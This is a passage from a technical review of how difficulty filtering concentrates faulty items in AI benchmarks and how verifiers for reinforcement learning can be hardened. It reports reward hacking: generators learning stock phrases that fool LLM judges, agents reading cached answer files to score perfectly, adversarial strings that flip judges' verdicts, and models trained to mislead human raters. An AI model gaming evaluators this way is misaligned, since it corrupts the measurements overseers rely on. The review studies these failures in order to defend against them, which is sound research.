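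| All 66 classifiers fail, on ImageNet-V2 | 46% | 67% |

The prediction was far off for ImageNet-A because the list of classes was shorter. With fewer wrong options, a classifier fails less often on good and bad labels alike. The filter lets few images through, but it is no better at picking out errors. When Guo allowed all 1,000 classes, the prediction came within 4 points.

The curve was too low on both ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, yet the strictest filters kept between 13 and 36 images, about half of them mislabelled. Guo suggests that the best classifiers almost never miss a correctly labelled CIFAR-10 image, which leaves few such images for the filter to keep.

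The same thing should happen to any benchmark whose solvers are close to perfect. Suppose a share K of the items is faulty, the solver never matches a faulty key, and it gets a fraction a of the valid items right. The faulty share of its failures is then

K / (K + (1 − K)(1 − a)).

If 5% of items are invalid and a solver fails all of them, invalid items make up 10% of its failures when it gets half the valid items right, 51% when it gets 95% right, and 84% when it gets 99% right. The effect is milder in ImageNet, where wrong labels account for 18% of the mistakes made by AlexNet, an early network, and 42% of those made by the most accurate of the 66 classifiers.

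### Filtered image benchmarks after release

The replays show what a filtering rule does to a pool of images, but builders usually clean the data after filtering. ImageNet-A started with web photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and people then selected clear pictures of single objects. For Guo's audit, one annotator reviewed 200 of the released images without seeing any model's output and reached a decision on 140. Of those, 14 (10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%) had a wrong label. That is no higher than the 11.1% in ImageNet, so the released benchmark shows no measurable enrichment in wrong labels.

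The estimate is loose, because the true share could be as high as 37% if all 60 undecided images were mislabelled. Still, it suggests that human selection can undo much of what a filter does. AdVQA, a set of questions about pictures, provides similar evidence. It includes questions that had fooled models but excludes those that annotators judged invalid. Its official answers are disputed less often than those of an unfiltered set (10.5% versus 19.2%).

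Two LLM judges that can read images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, could not have replaced the annotator. Guo counted an image as mislabelled when both judges flagged it. The pair found 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet validation images that difficulty filters had selected, but only one of the fourteen wrong labels that the annotator found in ImageNet-A. Treated as a verifier, the pair had a false-positive rate (the share of wrong labels it accepted) of 32% on the images used to validate it and 93% on ImageNet-A, the benchmark it was supposed to audit. An audit by the judges alone would have put ImageNet-A's error rate at 4%.

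ImageNet-Hard removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the labels changed the scores very little. Guo rescored models on the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting only the classes that people had found in each image. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a difference that could be chance, and no top-ten model moved more than two places in the ranking.

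The small change is the net result of two larger ones. The best model gained credit for 26% of its former errors and lost credit for 13% of its former successes, because the labels it had matched named things not in the picture. The two nearly cancelled because the model had many more successes than errors. Models that learn from ImageNet's labels presumably learn some of the labellers' mistakes too, much as a question-writing model gets credit for repeating its own wrong answer key. When Guo added the correct classes but kept accepting the old labels, the model's accuracy on the ImageNet half rose by 8 points instead of 1. A corrected score therefore depends heavily on whether the correction also removes undeserved credit.

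### Exam questions that models fail

The best-known filtered text benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. Its builders accepted a question only if current models failed it. None of the benchmarks in this section, including the image sets, came from a generator trained against a judge, so these measurements cover only the filtering step. The training experiments described earlier address whether training sends more bad items into the filter.

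In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues tried to check the whole exam. Outside experts judged each item's question, answer key and worked solution separately, and leading models attempted each item eight times. The team's own experts then decided on each item, rechecking those where the models and the key strongly disagreed. They passed 668 items unchanged. For items that seemed fixable, two expert teams independently proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge needed to judge them.

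One repaired question concerned speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. It asked how often drafts are accepted when the same model does both. The answer key gave less than 100%, because of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations. In theory the answer is exactly 100%, so a model that knew the theory would have been marked wrong.

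The 73% includes revised items whose only fault was in the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring, so the invalid share of the exam is smaller. The models' scores give a better estimate. On the text-only questions, seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points overall, and between 30 and 40 points on the items with a repaired question or key. If the whole gain came from the repaired items, their share of the text-only questions is the overall gain divided by the gain on those items. For GPT-5.2 that is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and the other six models give between 24% and 29%. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore seem to have had a fault that affected scoring, not counting any faulty questions among the uncertain ones.

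The seven models ranked in the same order on the full exam, except that two were no longer tied. On the repaired items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. The choice of which items to re-examine depended partly on models' answers, and models also proposed some of the repairs, so the corrections may favor answers that models tend to give.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the filtering effect more directly. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, and it failed every attempt on 98 of them. Physicists who reviewed those 98 traced 86 failures to a faulty question or answer key, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model's own mistakes. If a benchmark kept only the questions this model failed every time, 88% of them would have a faulty question or answer key.

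The exact figure is uncertain, because the reviewers saw an AI-written assessment of each question and initially disagreed on 24 of the 84 questions that two people checked. Even if all 24 were sound, at least 62 of the 98 would be faulty. The physicists did not review the questions the model had solved, so the fault rate before filtering is unknown, but it must have been at least 86 out of 202, or 43%. The new filter therefore at most roughly doubled the fault rate, which was already high after an earlier round of filtering against older models.

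GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47% to 79% after the 86 faulty questions were dropped. That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping any 86 questions that a model always fails would raise its score from 47% to about 82%, even if nothing was wrong with them. Choosing questions by one model's failures may also favour that model. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit and 3 points behind after it.

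Medical exams show the same concentration of faults. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions, and all twelve missed 107 of them. When Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys, it judged 65 of the 107 (61%) to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It faulted 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. No clinician confirmed these verdicts.

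On 94 of those 107 questions, at least eight of the twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. Such agreement is a good reason to check a key, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) screened its hardest problems for faulty keys and ambiguous wording, and was left with one on which 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value. Replacing keys by majority vote would have written that error into the benchmark.

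### Finding faulty items from patterns of scores

Checking every hard item by hand is expensive, so Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for a cheaper way to decide which ones to check. They start from a table of which models got which items right. If a model's average score captures everything about its ability, then the chance that model i gets item j right must take the form

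P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ the item's difficulty. This is the Rasch model from educational testing. A model one unit above an item's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time, and a model one unit below gets it right 27% of the time. More ability helps on every item, so models that do well on one should tend to do well on any other. An item that correlates negatively with the rest breaks this rule. Stronger models are doing worse on it than weaker ones, and a wrong key is a common reason.

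Truong and colleagues ranked the items in nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items and had reviewers, most of them subject experts, examine the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those 50 had real faults. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, checked both items that a related method had flagged and items it had not. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

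However, correlations can't be computed for the items a strict filter keeps. If every model fails an item, its column in the table is all zeros, and correlation is undefined for a column that never varies. To use the method, a builder would need answers from additional models, and at least some of those answers would have to match the key.

Truong and colleagues also tried an LLM judge as a first-pass reviewer. They gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the answer key and several models' responses for each of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Human reviewers found about 30 of these questions invalid, and 98% of the judge's flags were correct. This precision figure doesn't show how many faulty questions the judge missed. It also mostly reflects grading problems, which a judge can spot without solving the question. About 93% of the invalid questions had grading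 problems, such as a scoring program that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00", and only about one had a wrong key.

### When faulty items change a ranking

The largest change of rank also came from GSM8K. In an earlier revision, 88 of 997 questions were identified as ambiguous or having wrong answers in the key. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom before the revision and second from top afterwards. They don't give the scores for either ranking, but such a jump is plausible on a test where most strong models score near the maximum.

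Suppose model A gets 99% of the 909 valid questions right and model B gets 98%. A leads by 9 questions. If B happens to match 10 more of the 88 faulty keys than A does, B comes out ahead. More generally, if a share K of the items is faulty, A leads by g on the valid items, and B matches faulty keys more often by h, then

observed lead = (1 − K) × g − K × h,

and B overtakes A whenever g is smaller than K × h / (1 − K).

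At GSM8K's fault rate, an h of 10 points can cancel a lead of 1 point, which matters only when scores are near the maximum. If 60% of the items are faulty, the same h cancels a lead of 15 points. Differences that large occur in practice. Land found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels the method detected, compared with 38% for its peers. The model may have been trained on the benchmark or tuned to it.

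If h is close to zero, the models' ranking stays the same even at high fault rates. All twelve models missed the same 107 medical questions, so these questions limit the attainable score to 96.5% but can't change the ranking. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed all 125 questions that the auditor had faulted, the order of the twelve models stayed the same. ImageNet-Hard's ranking was also stable with a third of its labels wrong, probably because the leading models matched the wrong labels at similar rates.

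Faulty items reduce a benchmark's effective size even when they don't change the models' ranking. If 60 items in a 100-item benchmark have faulty answer keys that no model matches, only the other 40 can distinguish between models. At around 50% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 40 items is 8 points, so many of the differences on such a leaderboard would be noise.

Guo's data show that usable items run out quickly as the filter gets stricter. Of the 5,735 images that at least 50 classifiers failed, both relabellings confirmed 444 as showing only the labelled object. On those images, 36 classifiers not used in the filtering averaged 44%, up from 22% on the unchecked images, and one moved eight places in the ranking. Of the 1,892 images that all 66 failed, only 41 passed the same check, and the largest move was thirteen places. With so few images, chance must account for part of that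 reshuffling.

### Applying the curve to generated items

No one has measured enrichment in a benchmark that a model wrote, but Guo's formula gives a rough estimate. If 7.5% of a generated set is faulty, as in BenchMaker's audit, and the builder keeps the hardest tenth, about 29% of the kept items would be faulty. For the earlier example of 1,000 candidates screened at a 10% false-positive rate, the formula gives a faulty share of about 15% after the difficulty filter, half the 30% given there.

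The lower figure may be too optimistic for questions with short numerical answers. A wrong image label often names something that resembles the object, so some classifiers will choose it too. The strictest filter dropped about four fifths of ImageNet's mislabelled images for that reason. A solver is unlikely to reach the wrong number in an answer key unless it makes the mistake that produced it. Multiple-choice questions probably fall in between, since a solver can match a wrong key by guessing.

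A reward like VHG's also encourages the generator to write more of the items that a filter would enrich, whereas a photograph stays the same even if a classifier repeatedly misclassifies it. The starting fault rate in the formula could therefore change with each new batch.

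## Tests of repairs: ground truth, human audits and hardened verifiers

A difficulty filter concentrates any faults the verifier misses, so most repairs try to keep the verifier's false-positive rate (FPR) from rising during training. Nearly all the tests used answer generators, so applying the results to benchmark items is again an inference.

### Known answers on one prompt in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K word problems without rewarding it for matching the answer key. The model, with its current weights, also served as the evaluator. It received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes".

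For a while this worked about as well as rewarding correct answers, and accuracy rose from roughly 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. Solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including lines such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the rewards from four different evaluators smoothed the curve but did not prevent the collapse.

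Rentschler and Roberts then put the correct answer into the evaluator's prompt for some problems. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the longer run when 10% of problems included the answer, and slipped only slightly when 1% did. The answers appeared only in the evaluator's prompt, so the generator's input didn't show which problems had known answers.

They suggest that a few known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The form of the reward may matter too. Suppose the reward is the log probability of "Yes", and a stock phrase raises that probability from 95% to 99% on ordinary problems. Each use gains log(0.99/0.95), or about 0.04. On a problem where the evaluator is given the true answer, a wrong solution might get 1% instead of 99%, a loss of about 4.6, which outweighs 99 gains of 0.04. With a plain yes-or-no reward, the loss could be at most 1, and known answers on 1%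 of problems might not be enough.

Other experiments needed far more ground truth. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on every tenth training step, plateaus became mere delays. Preventing a collapse required using the checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the planted trigger. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study that used correct labels for 20% of its problems. The labels prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

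Trusted labels can also correct the training update directly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model's reward was rising as its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed that trend.

### What could anchor new items

A benchmark builder can't include a known answer to a new question in the judge's prompt, because the question doesn't exist until the generator writes it.

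A programmatic checker could cover part of the output. For example, a builder using VHG could ask for integrals on some prompts and general mathematics on the rest, and use SymPy to set the reward for the integrals. But because each prompt specifies the type of item, the generator could learn to write sound integrals and persuasive mistakes everywhere else. This check is therefore probably weaker than the hidden answers on GSM8K.

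A closer equivalent would be to have experts check a random 1% of drafts and use their verdicts in place of the judge's. At 256 drafts per step, a run of 400 steps produces 102,400 drafts, so the experts would check about 1,000. If each draft took half an hour, the checks would take experts roughly 500 hours, and training would have to wait for the verdicts. None of the studies described so far has tried this.

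Planted items are cheaper, but they test the judge instead of correcting the reward. A builder could add some valid items to each batch, along with copies containing a known fault, such as an altered answer key. The share of faulty copies that the judge accepts is its false positive rate for those faults. This rate doesn't cover faults that the generator has discovered and the builder hasn't thought of.

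In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) reports that one of 47 test cases for a contract-reviewing agent accidentally required it to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest review would do that, yet some runs scored 47 out of 47 because the agents had found cached files containing the expected answers. Without access to any files, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi now deliberately plants an impossible case so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

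A benchmark builder could similarly plant items with obviously wrong answer keys. These items would expose a judge that accepts almost everything, as Qwen3-235B did in the audit of CLAIM, but not a judge with a narrower blind spot.

### Judges trained to resist known tricks

Zhao and colleagues built their resistant judge, Master-RM, by cutting off model answers after the opening, labelling the fragments as wrong and adding them to the judge's training data. Gupta and Joshi report a false positive rate of 0.1% on the known strings, but note that this was measured on fixed outputs, not during reinforcement learning.

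Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for new strings by generating short text that a judge model would itself be likely to write in the response slot, then keeping those that changed its verdict from "No" to "Yes". They collected strings from six general-purpose models and tried them on Master-RM. On 2% to 10% of problems, depending on the test set, at least one string worked. When they added the strings to a wrong solution instead of replacing it, none fooled Master-RM.

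They also hardened a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and used it as a reward. Its 10,000 training examples were half correct answers and half bad responses, including the discovered strings and realistic wrong answers. Of the ten runs in each condition, five with the original judge collapsed on a set of competition mathematics problems and three on GSM8K, while none collapsed with the hardened judge. However, Gupta and Joshi report that a fresh search still found strings that hardened judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

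Variety in the training examples mattered more than quantity for at least one judge, the Llama-based Omni-Judge. When Li, Wu and Liu trained it on an ordinary sample of strings, at least one string from a separate pool still fooled it on 32% of problems. When they spread the sample across nine kinds of trick, that fell to 10%. A builder hardening a judge of benchmark items should therefore probably include many kinds of fault rather than thousands of items that are each missing a condition. Such examples are easy to make by deleting a condition from a valid item or changing its answer key.

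None of these tests shows that hardening stops a judge from accepting plausible errors. In the original judge's failed runs, 88% of the false positives were empty outputs, which a judge can learn to recognise. But a judge has to do the addition to reject the solution in Wang's experiment that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Hardening might teach a judge to look for dropped conditions, but it can't make up for a lack of mathematical skill.

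### Verifiers that keep learning

Another repair retrains the verifier along with the generator, so that an exploit stops working soon after the generator finds it. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier that compared each response with a trusted reference answer. After each update to the generator, the verifier trained on pairs of responses, each containing one that a programmatic checker had confirmed as correct and a version of it that an assistant model had altered to reach a wrong answer.

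The method relies on the checker's high precision. In a preliminary test, the checker accepted only 63% of all correct responses, but 96% of the responses it accepted were correct, which makes it a good source of correct examples. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
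| Fixed verifier | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Programmatic checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Retrained verifier | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed verifier, the Qwen model's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 and its accuracy collapsed. Retraining the verifier prevented this, but beat the programmatic checker by only half a percentage point. A builder who has such a checker could use it instead, and most benchmark items have neither a checker nor a trusted answer.

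Hong and colleagues also tested the verifier on a fixed set of labelled answers. The retrained version's accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout, and the frozen version that allowed the collapse scored 89.4%, so an ordinary accuracy test could not distinguish the two.

Some systems retrain the verifier without trusted answers. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the verifier learns from the generator's majority answers. The share of wrong answers it accepted (its FPR) fell from about 78% to just over 50%, which is still poor. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a larger difference between a frozen verifier, whose overall error rate rose above 35% as the generator improved, and a jointly trained one, whose error rate fell close to zero.

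*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs only examples of good answers. A judge learns to tell these reference answers from generated ones, and the generator gets a higher reward when the judge mistakes its answer for a reference. On multiplication of four-digit numbers, this method reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for training with an exact checker. However, it needs a capable judge. On a coding task, the score was 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter judge but only 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

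Another experiment used a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, to score abstracts written to pass for those of real biomedical papers. By the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With the retrained judge, the abstracts were varied. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, because the two judges were also different models and scored the abstracts differently.

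For a question generator, the references would be items written by people, and the judge would reward the generator for resembling them. A product of two numbers resembles the reference only if it is correct, but a question with a worked solution can resemble a human one in many ways even when its answer key is wrong. The judge might therefore reward style for a long time before it learned anything about validity.

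Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen and trained a critic instead. When they weakened the judge further, they could compensate by adding a round in which the generator answered the critic. Training was slower because only half of each batch improved the generator's solutions and the learning rate was a quarter of the usual one. They also cite a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. In benchmark generation, such a critic would lead the judge to reject valid items, which does less harm than accepting invalid ones unless most of the rejected valid items are hard.

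### Testing a verifier before training

Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it many odd inputs to see where it fails. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied fuzzing to programs that check mathematics answers, code and structured commands. Each test compared a deliberately buggy checker with a stricter version.

The buggy mathematics checker accepted the first number it found in a response, and so passed 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%. Checking for contradictory answers made no further difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance eliminated the remaining false passes. Developers can use this kind of breakdown to decide which fixes are worth making. Fuzzing needs no trained model and runs on an ordinary computer.

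Making a checker stricter can reduce the number of responses it can read. Ray tested a widely used checker, math-verify, on 100 responses, 60 of them labelled wrong. Math-verify could read 90 of the 100 responses and accepted ten of the 60 labelled wrong. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76 of the 100. All ten disputed responses contained the right value but lacked the required final-answer line, so whether they are wrong depends on the rules. Ray acknowledges that the strict checker is only a proxy for ground truth, and that having no false positives on these responses doesn't mean it would have none on others.

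An LLM judge has no strict version to compare it with, so a builder would need experts or a stronger model instead. Fuzzing also shows only what a verifier accepts, not which exploit a generator will learn first. Lyu and colleagues found that this depends on how often the generator already produces the exploit's pattern.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit before training can predict what will go wrong. The generator cited features of a request, such as the user's role, to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature would always pass.

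The audit gave each verifier pairs of explanations of known quality and measured how often it preferred the worse one. The flawed verifier did so 21% of the time and also scored explanations too highly on average. During training, its scores rose to 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The generator had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three determined the outcome. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.87.

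The audit and a short trial run together predicted the kind of failure each verifier would cause, but Arunkumar and colleagues could not reliably predict the amount of damage, which varied between replications. A builder could similarly audit a judge of benchmark items by preparing several versions of each item, from valid to badly flawed. This would work best for faults the builder already suspects. The original audit, for example, included padded explanations from the start.

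Code offers a more direct example of a useful audit. Gupta and Joshi report that they predicted false rewards from the leaky Python tests using only 16 samples per task, and that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives.

### A judge tuned on fifteen examples

A builder might instead adjust the judge's instructions until its verdicts match those of experts. Wahi did this for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 software directories, and an automated loop rewrote the instructions until the judge's scores exactly matched theirs on 80% of the directories. With the same instructions, exact agreement was only 51.9% on the full set of 54 directories.

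These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge matched the labels on only 16 of the 39 directories outside the tuning set, or 41%. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because a model calibrated to the engineers' scores labelled those 39. But 80% on 15 examples was weak evidence. Even without any tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%, and tuning on the same examples makes the figure too optimistic. Measuring 80% agreement to within six points would require about 170 labelled items not used in tuning.

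Four rounds of rewriting the scoring criteria left agreement on the full set between 42.6% and 46.3%, no better than with the original instructions. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of only five directories.

In an early version of the loop, measured agreement with the engineers improved because the judge stopped working. The loop had replaced the scoring criteria with a placeholder, and the scoring program could no longer read the judge's replies, so it filled in a 3 for every rating. Since the engineers' average rating was close to 3, the typical error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop kept the broken instructions until a person noticed.

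### How many items people need to check

Human audits don't depend on a judge's error rates, but their statistical limits are easy to overlook. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains no faulty ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If experts find no faults in 150 random items, the builder can be 95% confident that at most 2% of the benchmark is faulty. One fault among the 150 raises the limit to about 3.1%.

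This assumes that the experts notice every fault. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 4%. Planting a few known faults in the sample without telling the experts would give a rough estimate of how many they miss.

An average error rate also doesn't show where the faults are. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's items are faulty, all of them in the hardest tenth. A random sample of 150 would contain about 15 items from that tenth, four or five of them faulty, and the builder might reasonably report an error rate of 3%. If someone later kept only the hardest tenth as a "hard" version of the benchmark, 30% of its items would be faulty.

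The builder can avoid this by sampling the hardest items separately. If experts check 75 of the hardest tenth and 75 of the rest, and find 22 faults in the first group and none in the second, the overall rate is

0.1 × 22/75 + 0.9 × 0/75 = 2.9%.

Dividing 22 by 150 would give 15%, which is wrong because the sample contains far too many hard items.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped a model's answers by how confident the model was and simulated audits of 200 answers. The estimate of overall accuracy had a typical error of 4.6 percentage points when they sampled every group equally, and 2.5 when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. Equal sampling is still better for learning about a small group. A builder who plans to publish only hard items should draw most of the audit sample from those items.

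The same applies to stages of training. If the generator had learned to exploit the judge by the time it wrote the last fifth of the items, 10% of those might be faulty, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall rate would be only 2.8%. Checking 150 items in each of four groups (early and late, hard and easy) would take 600 reviews, or 1,200 with two experts per item.

### Auditors who can be misled

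Human judges can be fooled too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments shape the reward. According to Kenton and colleagues, it shows that such training can encourage outputs that are convincing but factually flawed. Replacing an LLM judge with a person therefore doesn't remove the generator's incentive to persuade.

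More recent models can write well enough to pass as experts. Bou and colleagues trained a generator to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles alone. People who had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate saw each abstract next to the real one and tried to pick the generated one. They were wrong 55% of the time, about what guessing would give, up from 44% before the generator was trained. Five LLM judges were wrong in only 35% of cases.

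The experts were looking for signs of machine writing, not errors, and the LLM judges' lower rate doesn't show that LLMs would be better at finding wrong keys. But the generator had no research results to work from, so any preliminary findings in its abstracts were invented. Specialists evidently couldn't recognise invented findings from the writing alone. An expert who starts an audit by reading a fluent worked solution faces a similar problem. Having experts solve the question before they see the key or the solution, as in the experiment proposed earlier, removes most opportunities for persuasion.

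### Combining people and judges

People can check a small sample to measure a judge's error rates, and the judge can then check everything else. If those rates are known, rearranging the earlier formula for the pass rate gives the true share of valid items:

valid share = (pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the earlier example, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% passed 74% of the items. Correcting for these error rates gives (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 80%, the true share of valid items.

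This saves human work only if the judge is good enough. Choi and colleagues compared the number of labels people must provide for a plain random audit with the number needed to calibrate a judge equally precisely. If A is the true share of valid items and J is TPR − FPR, the ratio is

A(1 − A)J² / [A√(TPR(1 − TPR)) + (1 − A)√(FPR(1 − FPR))]².

A ratio above 1 means the judge saves labels. For the judge above, with A at 80%, the ratio is 1.14, which saves about 12% of the labels. If the FPR were 20%, the ratio would be 0.77, and calibrating the judge would take 31% more labels than not using it.

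Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on MMLU-Pro, and only six had a ratio above 1. None did on an exam with pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but its ratio was 0.25, so using it would have required four times as many human labels as a plain audit. The true ratios are probably lower, because the calculation assumes that the builder already has enough wrong answers to measure the FPR. If 5% of a benchmark's items are invalid, experts would have to check about 1,000 items to find 50 invalid ones.

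Training against the judge also makes its measured error rates out of date. Suppose its FPR rises from 10% to 50% while 80% of the items remain valid. The judge will pass 82% of the items, and a builder who uses the old FPR will calculate that 90% are valid. The correction needs new labels from the final batch, including some for items the judge rejected.

A safer combination uses judges only to group items for human review. A builder could put the items on which two judges disagree into one group and the rest into another, have experts check a random sample of each, and weight the results by group size. Choi and colleagues, who grouped items by a model's confidence scores, show that this kind of estimate remains valid even if the scores are badly calibrated. The same reasoning should apply to groups defined by judges' verdicts. If the judges get worse, the estimate becomes less precise but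 not biased.

### Repairs tested against one kind of error

Gupta and Joshi surveyed the repairs and found that researchers had tested almost all of them against only one kind of error. The table summarises the families most relevant to benchmark generation.

| Repair | Errors used in the tests | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting training for known error rates | Mostly random errors | Needs the rates; failed on wrong keys that matched the model's own mistakes |
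| Stronger verifiers | Wrong rejections; exploited judges | More computing for small gains; FPR rarely reported |
| Hardened judges | Known and newly found strings | One pairing of generator and judge |
| Audits of data and tests | Wrong labels; leaky tests | Covers only what someone audits |
| Occasional use of a perfect checker | Planted triggers | Needs the checker on 10% to 50% of steps |
| Voting that allows for shared errors | Correlated judges; known strings | No tests in reinforcement learning |

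Only seven of the studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, and each used one task or a few models. The survey found no repair shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once. The evidence is also narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

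To make future results easier to compare, Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol. Its main requirements are:

- the verifier's exact version and settings
- its false-positive and false-negative rates on the generator's own outputs, at the start and end of training
- its responses to adversarial probes
- a trusted measure of correctness alongside the training reward
- results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, with the variation between runs
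- tests on more than one model family
- audited reference answers, with the verdicts and code made public.

The protocol was written for answer generators. To meet its second requirement for a question generator, a builder would need experts to label both accepted and rejected drafts from the start and end of training.
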